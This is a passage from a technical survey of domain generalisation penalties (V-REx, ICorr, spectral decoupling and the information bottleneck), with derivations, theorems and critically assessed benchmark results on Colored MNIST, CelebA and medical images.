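minimise over f: Σ_e R_e(f) + β·Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f))

As the penalty weight β grows without limit, only predictors with equal risk across all domains remain. *VIBR* (2023), a paper on training agents to act on visual input, starts from this equal-risk constraint and presents V-REx as a softened version of it.

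*Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) objects that V-REx does not follow from the extrapolation framework. That is fair for three or more domains, where MM-REx and V-REx weight the domains differently. With two domains the objectives are similar, because both penalise the gap between the two risks. Doubling the MM-REx objective gives R_1 + R_2 + (1 − 2·λ_min)·|R_1 − R_2|, which penalises the absolute gap, while the V-REx penalty is a quarter of the squared gap, (R_1 − R_2)². The squared version is smoother, because the gradient of MM-REx jumps whenever a different domain becomes the worst. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective, and expected it to be more practical.

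The size of β has no obvious meaning by itself. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) supplies one by treating domains as random draws and minimising a quantile of the risk, for instance the level that 90% of domains stay below. If risks are normally distributed across domains, a quantile is the mean plus some number z of standard deviations. Dividing the V-REx objective by m puts it in the same form, with

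z = β·σ / m

where σ is the standard deviation of the training risks. For risks of 0.2 and 0.4 and β = 100, z is 5, which is extremely cautious. For risks of 0.29 and 0.31, the same β gives z = 0.5, or roughly the 69th percentile. So a fixed β asks for less and less caution as the risks approach each other.

### How the penalty reweights the domains

The gradient of the V-REx objective explains most of its behaviour. Write R̄ for the mean of the training risks. The variance is (1/m) Σ_e (R_e − R̄)², and its gradient is

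(2/m) Σ_e (R_e − R̄)(∇R_e − ∇R̄)

The part with ∇R̄ drops out, because the deviations R_e − R̄ sum to zero. Adding the gradient of the summed risks gives

Σ_e [ 1 + (2β/m)(R_e − R̄) ]·∇R_e

V-REx is therefore ERM with a changing weight on each domain. Domains with above-average risk count for more and the others for less. Take two domains with risks of 0.2 and 0.4 and β = 100. The mean is 0.3, so the weights are

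- 1 + 100 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −9 for the easier domain
- 1 + 100 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 11 for the harder domain

A negative weight means that this part of the step raises the easier domain's risk. At β = 10 the weights would be 0 and 2, and the easier domain would have no influence on that step. The weights always add up to m, as they do in ERM, so if both domains have the same gradient, the step is the ordinary ERM step and both risks fall. If the gradients have equal length but point in different directions, the easier domain's risk rises unless the cosine of the angle between them is above 9/11. Features that help both domains equally are therefore still easy to learn under V-REx, and the penalty acts on those that help one domain more than the other.

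On Colored MNIST, switching from the colour rule to the correct shape rule necessarily raises the error in both training domains. The increase is larger in the domain where colour is more reliable.

Krueger and colleagues trained networks with increasing β and saw the risk become flatter across domains with different colour correlations, as the networks shifted from colour to shape. The worst training risk was lowest at β = 100, so group DRO would prefer that solution, although a larger β made performance more even. They also compared the methods at the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM, exchanging only the penalty:

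| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The three methods that penalise differences between domains are within three points of each other. Some of these results involved tuning on the test domain, so they show what the penalties can achieve rather than what someone without test data should expect.

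### When equal risks identify the causes

IRM's link to causality goes through the best classifier in each domain. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can be enough, given three assumptions:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
- Domains differ only by interventions on the inputs, that is, by changes to how the inputs get their values. The rule that produces the label from its causes stays the same.
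- Given its causes, the label is equally hard to predict at every input.

Both of their theorems concern a predictor that has the lowest risk among all predictors whose risk is exactly equal in every domain of some set.

Theorem 1 covers linear systems with normal noise and squared error. Suppose each input has three domains that fix it at different values. Then the predictor must have the true causal weights, so every input that is not a direct cause has a weight of zero.

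The number three comes from a quadratic equation. Suppose some of the predictor's weights are wrong. Among the wrongly weighted inputs, pick one, X_j, that does not influence any of the others, and let α be the difference between its true weight and the predictor's. Fixing X_j at the value x makes the prediction error α·x + Z, where Z collects the label noise and the errors from all the other wrong weights. Because X_j influences none of these, Z has the same distribution for every x. The risk is then

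α²x² + 2α·E[Z]·x + E[Z²]

A quadratic takes any value at no more than two points. Two interventions can give equal risks, as x = 2 and x = −2 do when E[Z] = 0, but a third value of x must give a different risk. The risks can therefore be equal in all three domains only if α = 0, which contradicts the assumption that the weight was wrong.

The number of domains required grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so 20 inputs require 60 interventions, which is a lot of controlled experiments. However, the theorem places a weaker condition on the predictor than invariant causal prediction does, because only the average squared error has to match across domains.

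Theorem 2 drops the linearity assumption but requires far more domains, every one that an intervention on the inputs could produce, and a loss that only the true probabilities minimise, such as cross-entropy. Under these conditions the predictor must output the true distribution of the label given its causes. The causal predictor has the same risk in every domain, because the label is always equally hard to predict. Any other predictor gives a wrong distribution at some input x, and one of the domains contains only that x, so its risk there is higher than the causal predictor's. Krueger and colleagues offer the theorem only as insight, since nobody has infinitely many domains. They note that even with all these domains ERM would not in general find the causal predictor, because its solution depends on how common each domain is.

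*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* later weakened the conditions of Theorem 1. Only the equation for the label has to be linear, and the inputs may change in any way that leaves a certain system of quadratic equations with a single solution. Any method that infers causes from equal risks still requires the causal predictor to have the same risk in every domain.

### Covariate shift

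Under pure covariate shift, IRM offers little advantage over ERM, but V-REx can still change the solution if the model cannot fit every input well. A small example from Krueger and colleagues, with numbers added, shows the difference. A model must label items "cheap" or "costly" with no useful information about them. Labelling a cheap item costly incurs a loss of 1, and labelling a costly item cheap incurs a loss of 3. Costly items make up 5% of one training domain and 15% of the other.

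ERM always answers "cheap". Its training risks are 0.15 and 0.45, but its risk would be 3 in a domain with only costly items. The equal-risk solution answers "cheap" a quarter of the time, which gives a risk of 0.75 whatever the share of costly items. No other strategy has a lower worst-case risk. However, its training risk is two and a half times the ERM average, so it makes sense only if large shifts are likely.

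To test this on images, Krueger and colleagues added covariate shift to Colored MNIST, keeping the original difference in how well colour predicts the label. A number p between 0 and 0.5 controlled the shift, and at p = 0 the two training domains did not overlap at all. V-REx clearly outperformed IRM in all three variants at the original settings. To check that IRM had not simply received bad settings, they drew 340 random combinations of settings for each value of p and counted how many beat the 50% accuracy of random guessing. At strong shifts the counts were these:

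| What is unbalanced between the training domains | p | V-REx above chance | IRM above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 against digits 5–9 | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digits 1, 2, 6 and 7 against the rest, without 0 and 5 | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0% |
| Two versions of red and two versions of green | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

These percentages amount to roughly 15, 81 and 7 successes out of 340. They support the claim that V-REx can cope with shifts where IRM fails, but beating chance in 2% of attempts is a weak reason to use the method, particularly when the successful attempts can be identified only with test data.

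Krueger and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, on simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agent saw a noisy version of the robot's state, plus a clean copy of one or two of its components multiplied by a factor that depended on the domain. The agent could easily come to rely on the clean copy to predict rewards, but the copy's scale changed at test time. They chose the penalty settings on a separate task, balancing a pole on a cart, then averaged ten runs on each of two other tasks, walking and spinning an object with a finger. V-REx outperformed both IRM and ERM.

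An independent test in engineering favoured V-REx over ERM. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) turned handwritten digits into blocks of material with a stiff digit in a soft background, and trained networks to predict the change in elastic energy when the block is stretched. The digit was 100 or 90 times as stiff as the background in training, and 75 or 50 times as stiff in the test domains. With a convolutional network, V-REx had test errors of 8.8 and 7.9, against 22.5 and 35.8 for ERM, where the energies had a standard deviation of about 46. At stiffness ratios of 25 and 10, where the digit itself begins to deform, V-REx had errors of 7.7 and 10.6, against 42.9 and 31.2 for ERM.

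Unlike in most of the Colored MNIST experiments, Yuan and colleagues chose penalty weights here without looking at test data. But they discarded weights so small that training looked like ERM, even if those weights had the lowest validation error. V-REx was not always the best method. IRM did better with a simpler network, and a method that aligns the domains' gradients did better when letters replaced the digits. On the usual image benchmarks, V-REx performs about as well as ERM.

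### A noisy domain looks like a badly fitted one

A high risk can mean that the predictor is bad or that the label is hard to predict. The V-REx penalty depends only on the risks, so it is the same in both cases. In the example with risks of 0.2 and 0.4, suppose the higher risk comes entirely from noise. The weights are still −9 and 11, but training cannot lower the higher risk, so it can close the gap only by making predictions worse in the easier domain.

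Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this on the linear regression problems from the IRM experiments, where some inputs cause the label and others are its effects. The figures below are mean squared errors in the weights, for the version without hidden variables or scrambled inputs:

| Noise that differs between domains | Weights measured | IRM | V-REx | V-REx, risks adjusted for label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
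| In the effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| In the effects | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| In the label | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| In the label | Effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

V-REx is nearly as accurate as IRM when the noise in the effects varies, but it puts large weights on the effects when the noise in the label varies. IRM does better in the second case because its condition depends only on the average label at each feature value, which zero-mean noise does not change.

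The last column shows an attempted fix that corrects each domain's risk for its label variance before comparing the risks. It reduced the largest error but ruined the cases that had worked. One likely reason is that label variance includes the part that the inputs can explain, and a good predictor should not get an allowance for that part.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the goal. As *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* points out, the causal predictor's error grows without limit as the label noise grows. But an effect of the label that is measured with constant precision can predict the label equally well in every domain. IRM's condition is therefore preferable for identifying causes, while the equal-risk solution may be preferable for keeping the error stable, provided the effect is measured with the same precision in new domains.

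Noise that is the same in every domain is much less of a problem. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, flipped a growing share of the training labels in Colored MNIST and found that ERM lost accuracy much faster than V-REx and IRM. Large networks can memorise wrong labels, which lowers the ERM objective. But after 20,000 training steps with 25% of labels flipped, networks trained with V-REx and IRM had memorised few of the wrong labels. This is somewhat surprising, because a network that memorises everything has zero risk in every domain and therefore no V-REx penalty. Qiao and Low attribute the resistance to the gradients, which under a strong penalty can reverse direction before the network becomes confident about individual examples. On photographs, neither method consistently beat ERM.

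### Penalising the association with the label instead

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, propose a penalty for domains with unequal noise, called ICorr. It keeps the V-REx form but replaces each domain's risk with the association between output and label:

Σ_e R_e(f) + λ·Var_e( E_e[ (f(X) − E_e[f(X)])·Y ] )

They call the inner quantity a correlation, but it is a covariance because it isn't divided by the standard deviations of f and Y. It is close to E_e[Φ(X)·Y], which Huh and Baidya's MRI keeps equal across domains, and the two are equal when the average label is zero. The idea is that noise unrelated to the label changes the risk but not this covariance.

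Jin and colleagues begin with the two-bit problem on which IRMv1 fails, with predictors w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ and a shape bit that is wrong 10% of the time. Without extra noise, V-REx solves it. Setting the two domains' risks equal leaves

w₂·(0.8·w₁ − 1) = 0

so either the colour weight w₂ is zero or w₁ is 1.25. The lowest risk with w₂ = 0 is 0.18, at the correct predictor 0.8·X₁, while w₁ = 1.25 gives at least 0.28. ICorr finds the same predictor.

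They then add random noise to both input bits, with a different mean and variance in each domain. ICorr still ignores colour and has a loss of 0.1805 on noise-free data. Jin and colleagues report that V-REx with an unlimited penalty weight collapses to the zero predictor, with a loss of 0.50. The equal-risk condition does not require that collapse, because it is one equation in two unknown weights. The solution with the lowest training risk is roughly 0.7·X₁ + 0.2·X₂, which uses colour and has a loss of about 0.27 when colour is wrong 90% of the time. So unequal noise does make V-REx perform worse here, but an exact solution would have a lower loss than the reported one.

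On Colored MNIST itself, Jin and colleagues added noise to the images of one training domain only. The mean test accuracies over 100 runs, on clean test images, were these:

| Variance of the added noise | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | ICorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.1% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 43.2% | 53.7% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 31.2% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

ICorr keeps more of its accuracy than the others, but its average is barely above random guessing at the lower noise level and below it at the higher one. Its accuracy also varies widely between runs, from 26.7% to 69.4% at the lower level.

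The gains were smaller on noisy versions of two image collections, PACS and VLCS. Averaged over each collection's four test domains, ICorr scored 89.5% on PACS and 80.4% on VLCS, compared with 87.8% and 78.4% for V-REx and 87.0% and 78.0% for ERM. These figures come from checkpoints chosen with test-domain data.

ICorr replaces the assumption of equal noise with the assumption that the stable features, before noise, have the same distribution in every domain. Under this assumption, Jin and colleagues prove that the right predictor has the same covariance with the label in every domain. If the stable features vary more widely in one domain than in another, the right predictor's covariance with the label is larger there, and ICorr penalises it. V-REx does not penalise the right predictor under this kind of covariate shift, because the predictor's risk stays the same. ICorr also handles only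 some kinds of label noise. Independent noise added to a numerical label leaves the covariance unchanged, but flipping a share η of two-class labels at random multiplies it by 1 − 2η, so ICorr penalises the right predictor when flip rates differ between domains.

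## Spectral decoupling: penalising large logits

Spectral decoupling (SD) can train on a single pooled dataset because, unlike IRM, V-REx and ICorr, it does not compare domains. On Colored MNIST, SD is meant to make the network learn shape while still letting it use colour.

### Gradient starvation

Let y_i be the label of example i, written as +1 or −1, and let ŷ_i be the network's logit. Their product m_i = y_i·ŷ_i is the *margin* of the example. It is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows with the network's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m_i)), and the size of its slope is

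α_i = 1 / (1 + e^(m_i))

The weight on an example's gradient is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. If colour alone gives most images a margin of 5, those images contribute almost nothing to further training, even though they also contain evidence about shape. *Gradient Starvation* is named after this effect.

The paper's first example is a small network that separates two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the crescents are shifted slightly to leave a gap of 0.1 between the classes, a straight line can separate them. The network then relies on the horizontal coordinate and ignores the vertical one, so its boundary runs very close to some of the points. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary,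 but SD did.

Pezeshki and colleagues also borrow a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can fit the book perfectly by learning to follow the arrows. This does no harm in itself, but it leaves no training error to make the network learn chess.

### Features, strengths and responses

To define starvation precisely, Pezeshki and colleagues study very wide networks, whose outputs change almost linearly with their parameters θ during training. After subtracting the starting values, the logits on the training set are

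ŷ = Φ₀θ

where Φ₀ holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each parameter at the start of training. Let Y be the diagonal matrix of labels. A singular value decomposition then splits the problem into separate directions:

YΦ₀ = U S Vᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a "feature". The diagonal entry s_j of S is the strength of feature j, and column j of U gives the weight of that feature in each example. The network's *response* to the features is

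z = UᵀYŷ = S Vᵀθ

so z_j measures how much the network has come to use feature j. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger lowers the response to j at the end of training:

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens in a minimal case with two classes and two features, when training uses cross-entropy and weight decay. The first feature must be stronger than the second, and each must appear mainly in its own examples, with only a small weight δ in the others. The proof relies on approximations that hold when δ and the weight decay are small.

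### How the logit penalty cancels the coupling

The starting point is cross-entropy with weight decay, Σ_i log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖². The derivation has four steps:

1. Rewrite each loss term as a maximum over α_i between 0 and 1, log(1 + e^(−m_i)) = max [ H(α_i) − α_i·m_i ], where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α_i. The maximum occurs at the α_i defined above.
2. Minimise over θ. The remaining expression is quadratic in θ, so the answer is exact: θ = (1/λ)Φ₀ᵀYα.
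3. Substitute this back, which leaves a maximisation over α alone.
4. Follow the gradient uphill at rate η:

dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ)·U S² Uᵀ α ]

The (i, j) entry of the matrix U S² Uᵀ is large when examples i and j share strong features. Fitting example j then also raises the margin of example i, so α_i falls and example i contributes less to learning anything else.

SD replaces (λ/2)‖θ‖² with (λ/2)‖ŷ‖². Since ‖ŷ‖² equals ‖S Vᵀθ‖², the minimisation in step 2 now brings in a factor S⁻², and the matrix becomes U S² S⁻² Uᵀ, which is the identity. What remains is

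dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ ]

Each α_i now follows its own equation, independently of the other examples, which is what "decoupled" means. The cancellation holds for any amount of coupling, but only if the network is flexible enough to give every training example any logit.

The penalty for using a feature gives a more direct explanation. Under weight decay, producing a response z_j from a feature of strength s_j incurs a penalty of z_j²/s_j², so stronger features incur a smaller penalty for the same response. Under SD, the penalty is z_j² regardless of strength. For features of strength 6 and 2, the weight decay penalty for the same response is nine times smaller with the stronger feature, while the SD penalty is equal for both.

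Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the difference with two training examples. The first feature appears in them with weights 0.8 and 0.6, and the second with weights −0.6 and 0.8. The second feature keeps a strength of 2 while the first grows from 2 to 6. Setting λ = 1 and solving the equations gives these responses:

| Penalty | Strength of feature 1 | Response to feature 1 | Response to feature 2 |
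|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2 | 1.46 | 0.21 |
| Weight decay | 6 | 3.62 | 0.16 |
| SD | 2 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| SD | 6 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Under weight decay, the response to the second feature falls as the first feature gets stronger, and the ratio between the two responses rises from 7 to 23. Under SD the ratio stays at 7, so the stronger feature doesn't become more dominant, although SD doesn't make the response to the weaker feature larger in absolute terms here.

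Every example has the same equation, so they all end with the same margin m, which satisfies λm = 1/(1 + e^m). At λ = 0.01 this margin is about 3.4, so the network gives each training label a probability of about 97%. Without a penalty, the margins would keep growing.

The proof's equations describe gradient ascent on α, whereas ordinary training changes θ and reaches the same end point by a different path. The "features" are directions in a matrix of derivatives, which may not correspond to separate properties such as colour and shape. There is no theorem about error on an unseen domain. If the weaker features are also spurious, SD still gives them more influence.

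### Shape can outvote colour

Pezeshki and colleagues merged the two training domains of Colored MNIST and trained networks on them with SD. Without using domain labels, SD reached a test accuracy close to that of IRM and V-REx, which both use them. To find out how, the researchers tested the trained networks on altered images, including blank ones that showed only the colour. On the blank images in the test domain, a network that relies on colour should score about 10%, and one that doesn't use colour should score about 50%.

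IRM scored 49.6%, which means it had stopped using colour. ERM and SD both scored 9.4%, so both had learned the spurious feature. They differed in how sure they were, as the entropy of their predictions shows (zero means complete certainty):

| Measurement in the test domain | ERM | SD |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with colour only | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Entropy with colour only | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy with colour and shape | 23.9% | 67.2% |

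Suppose colour adds 10 to the logit for one class and shape adds 2 to the logit for the other, so colour determines the prediction. If the spectral decoupling penalty on large logits reduces colour's contribution to 1.5 and leaves shape's at 2, shape determines the prediction, although the network still uses colour.

However, the SD objective itself does not favour shape over colour here. Take an input whose label is +1 with probability p. The slope of the SD objective at a logit of zero is ½ − p, so the best logit is positive whenever p is above one half, whatever the value of λ. SD therefore changes the ideal predictor's confidence but not its decisions. Colour is the more reliable feature in the pooled training data, so a flexible network that fully minimised the objective would follow colour when it conflicts with shape, as ERM does. Such a network would classify at least 85% of training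 images correctly, whereas the reported SD network classified 70.0% correctly. The good test result must therefore come from how training proceeded and when it stopped.

The settings support this reading. The penalty had a weight of only 0.00002 and took effect after 450 training steps. Pezeshki and colleagues chose these settings with access to the test domain, as they did for the other methods, and present the result only as a probe of what SD can do. They also noticed that ordinary overfitting begins at step 450, so one might be able to choose when to start the penalty without test data.

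### Hair colour and perturbed images

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and gender is the spurious feature, because blond men make up only 0.85% of the 162,000 training images. A network can do well on average while failing on that group, so the main measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
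|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.61% | 40.35% |
| SD, four-parameter version | 91.64% | 83.24% |
| Group DRO | 91.76% | 87.78% |

SD more than doubles worst-group accuracy but lowers average accuracy by three points. Group DRO does better still, but it uses gender labels during training.

The version of SD in this experiment penalises (λ/2)‖ŷ − γ‖², which draws the logits towards a target γ instead of towards zero, as in the derivation's version. Each class has its own λ and γ, so there are four numbers to tune. The search selected the values with the best worst-group performance, which requires gender labels to measure. So although SD trains without group labels, this result depended on them. The test is also easier than domain generalisation because the training set contains some blond men.

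In a third experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues slightly altered images from the CIFAR collections in the direction most likely to cause a mistake. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on the altered images rose from 30.1% with ERM to 67.7% with SD. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 14.3% to 24.9%. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. The researchers chose λ by the average performance on ordinary and altered images, so it was tuned partly for this kind of alteration. The experiment shows that SD can increase the distance between images and the decision boundary, which is not the same as performing well in a new domain.

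### Another explanation: equal margins

SD also works in cases that the starvation theory does not cover. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 training points and 300 inputs. One input is the label itself, so it is a perfect stable feature. Another is a spurious feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large. The rest are noise.

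A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on test data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. On linearly separable data, cross-entropy training approaches the solution with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because the spurious input is large, it needs a weight of only 0.1 to produce that margin, while the stable input needs a weight of 1. The spurious feature disagrees with the label on about a hundred training examples, and the classifier fits those by memorising their noise.

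Leaving the noise aside, an example has one of two margins:

- w_stable + 10·w_spurious, if the spurious feature agrees with the label
- w_stable − 10·w_spurious, if it does not

The two are equal only if w_spurious is zero. Puli and colleagues prove that when there are more examples than inputs, a classifier with the same margin on every example uses only the stable feature. SD pushes margins towards a common value, and in this experiment it reached 100% test accuracy.

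The starvation theorem cannot explain that success. It assumes that any two training examples have almost nothing in common, but here two examples with the same label and the same spurious value have an inner product of 101 before noise. Puli and colleagues designed three other losses that discourage large margins, and these worked too. The equal-margin account is also incomplete. When a network has more parameters than examples, many solutions have equal margins, and some may use the spurious feature. The account also assumes that the stable feature always predicts the label correctly, but shape in Colored MNIST is wrong 25% of the time. A classifier based on shape alone therefore cannot give every example the same positive margin.

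Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that limiting margins is sometimes not enough. When λ is large, the logits are small, and the loss of an example with margin m is close to log 2 − m/2 + m²/8. Adding the penalty λm²/2 gives a quadratic with a negative linear term and a positive squared term, like the squared loss (1 − m)². For linear networks, Lim and colleagues prove that the decision boundary under SD approaches the squared-loss boundary as λ grows.

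That boundary can still depend mostly on a spurious feature. In their model the data form clusters, and most examples belong to clusters in which the spurious feature predicts the label. Suppose there are two clusters, with centres of length 1 at right angles, and the first contains 90% of the data. If the variance within each cluster is 1, the squared-loss solution gives the two directions weights of size 0.47 and 0.09. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. So when examples vary widely within clusters, the majority's feature dominates even if the loss does not favour large margins. This counts against a conjecture in *Gradient Starvation* that squared loss is more robust because it avoids starvation.

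Other recent work explains shortcuts by *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to prefer simple functions. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), this preference exists even before training, so changing the training loss may not remove it. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between a rule's length and how well it describes the data. They predict that a network moves from a simple spurious feature to a more complex feature once there is enough data for the better fit to outweigh the extra length. If so, more data could partly replace SD where the complex feature predicts better, but not on Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature predicts better in training.

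*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) further supports the observation that networks leave useful features unlearned. Networks trained on tissue scans, textiles and other images where fine texture matters relied mostly on smooth variation such as shading, even though the finer detail predicted the label better. Removing the smooth components from both training and test images improved accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and up to 40% on corrupted ones. This method takes the shortcut out of the input, whereas SD leaves it there and relies on other features to outweigh it.

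Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect a network from overfitting when training and test data share the same dominant feature.

### Later tests

The CelebA result looks less dramatic against a better baseline. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method and found that these alone could change ERM's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. They also tested bird photographs with misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds) and online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity (CivilComments). Like the original CelebA experiment, theirs used a version of SD with separate targets for each class. Worst-group accuracies, averaged over two runs, were these:

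| Dataset | ERM, tuned with group labels | SD, tuned with group labels | ERM, tuned without | SD, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

When both methods are tuned, SD's advantage on CelebA is about 9 points instead of 43. But SD is ahead on all three datasets, even when the settings are chosen without group labels. This is better evidence for SD than the original experiment, though there were only two runs, and ERM's score on CelebA varied widely between them.

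Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) tested SD against a shortcut they had added to the data in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*. They cut small squares out of 25% of the benign prostate images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, then reversed the pattern in the test set. The plain version of SD did not help. The four-parameter version raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, compared with 87.5% for networks trained without the misleading correlation. However, they had tuned its parameters on the test set, and small changes to them removed much of the gain.

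SD did better on ordinary differences between hospitals. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks on slides from Helsinki and tested them on four datasets that were increasingly unlike the training data. The plain version of SD, tuned without test data, beat weight decay by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on slides from a hospital in the Netherlands, where SD also beat weight decay combined with a standard correction for staining differences.

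A third experiment, on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, had a natural shortcut. Adding a large collection of COVID-negative images from a single Spanish centre made it easy to predict the label from an image's source. Performance on outside data fell by almost the same amount with both methods, 0.065 and 0.067 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so SD did not prevent the model from using the shortcut. (The paper's text credits SD with the higher scores overall, but the figures in the same passage are higher for weight decay.) Pohjonen and colleagues suggest that the source was too easy to detect, and advise removing obvious spurious correlations from the data before training.

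*Continual Feature Selection* (2022) tested SD on networks that learn tasks one after another. In an experiment where the spurious feature agreed with the label in every training example, SD greatly improved a method that replays old examples. Methods that give more weight to examples where the spurious feature fails cannot help in this setting, because there are no such examples. SD still can, provided that the network can learn the other features. This would probably be harder with more complex spurious features, according to the paper.

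## The information bottleneck: penalising variation in the representation

Spectral decoupling encourages a network to use more of the features that predict the label. The information bottleneck penalty, by contrast, favours a representation that keeps as little information as possible while still predicting the label well. Ahuja and colleagues brought this penalty to domain generalisation to deal with a case that IRM does not solve, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

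### Many predictors without errors

In the cow and camel photographs, the animal's shape determines the label. Ahuja and colleagues reduce this case to two features. The stable feature X₁ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the label always equals it. The spurious feature X₂ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The probability that X₂ equals X₁ is above one half and differs between domains.

A linear classifier predicts "cow" when w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ is positive. If w₁ is larger than |w₂|, the first term always outweighs the second and the classifier makes no errors in any training domain. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.9) are therefore equally good. Both also satisfy IRM's constraint, because no classifier can do better than zero errors. Even infinitely many domains would not remove the spurious features, whereas in linear regression enough varied domains do.

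The two classifiers give different labels only when the background takes a value that never occurred in training. On ordinary sand, the second one gives a cow a score of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is still "cow". On a new surface with X₂ = −2, the score is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is "camel".

Ahuja and colleagues call the stable features *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once those features are known. This holds for most data that people label by looking at the object, although someone labelling a blurred animal may use the background. In the original Colored MNIST, shape is only *partially informative*, because colour is a copy of the noisy label, so it carries information about the noise.

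### Support overlap

The *support* of a feature is the set of values it can take in a domain. *Support overlap* means that every value in a new domain also occurs in at least one training domain, although how often each value occurs can change. Support overlap can be assumed for the stable features, the spurious features, or combinations of the two. In the example, the surface with X₂ = −2 violates this assumption for the spurious feature.

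The theory covers linear classification, where the label depends on which side of a flat boundary the stable features lie, and noise flips the label with constant probability q. Suppose the stable features are bounded and the boundary runs through a gap between the classes in the training data. A slightly tilted boundary then fits the data just as well, and a new domain's examples can fall where the two boundaries disagree. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without support overlap for the stable features, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every new domain. Linear regression avoids this problem because numerical labels determine the slope, which also holds outside the training range.

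The guarantees are these:

| Task | Stable features informative | Stable overlap | Spurious overlap | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fully or partially | No | Either | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Classification | Fully | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partially | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Classification | Fully | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
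| Classification | Partially | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regression | Fully | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partially | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

IB-IRM has a guarantee wherever one is possible, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows how informative the stable features are. The guarantees hold for exact solutions with unlimited data, and each has further conditions. For example, ERM's success with fully informative features requires the training and test environments to overlap in their combinations of stable and spurious values.

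Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that overlap of the stable features is a stronger assumption than necessary. It is enough that every linear classifier that is optimal on the stable features in training is also optimal on them in the new domain. The stable features can therefore take new values there, as long as those values lie well away from the decision boundary.

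### From least entropy to a variance penalty

The entropy of a random quantity Z measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Z) = −Σ_z P(z)·log₂ P(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Z is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Z:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

The information bottleneck principle, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, is to make I(X; Z) small while preserving what Z reveals about the label. This mutual information equals H(Z) − H(Z | X). If Z = Φ(X) and the network adds no randomness, knowing X leaves no uncertainty about Z, so H(Z | X) is zero and limiting I(X; Φ(X)) is the same as limiting the entropy of Φ(X).

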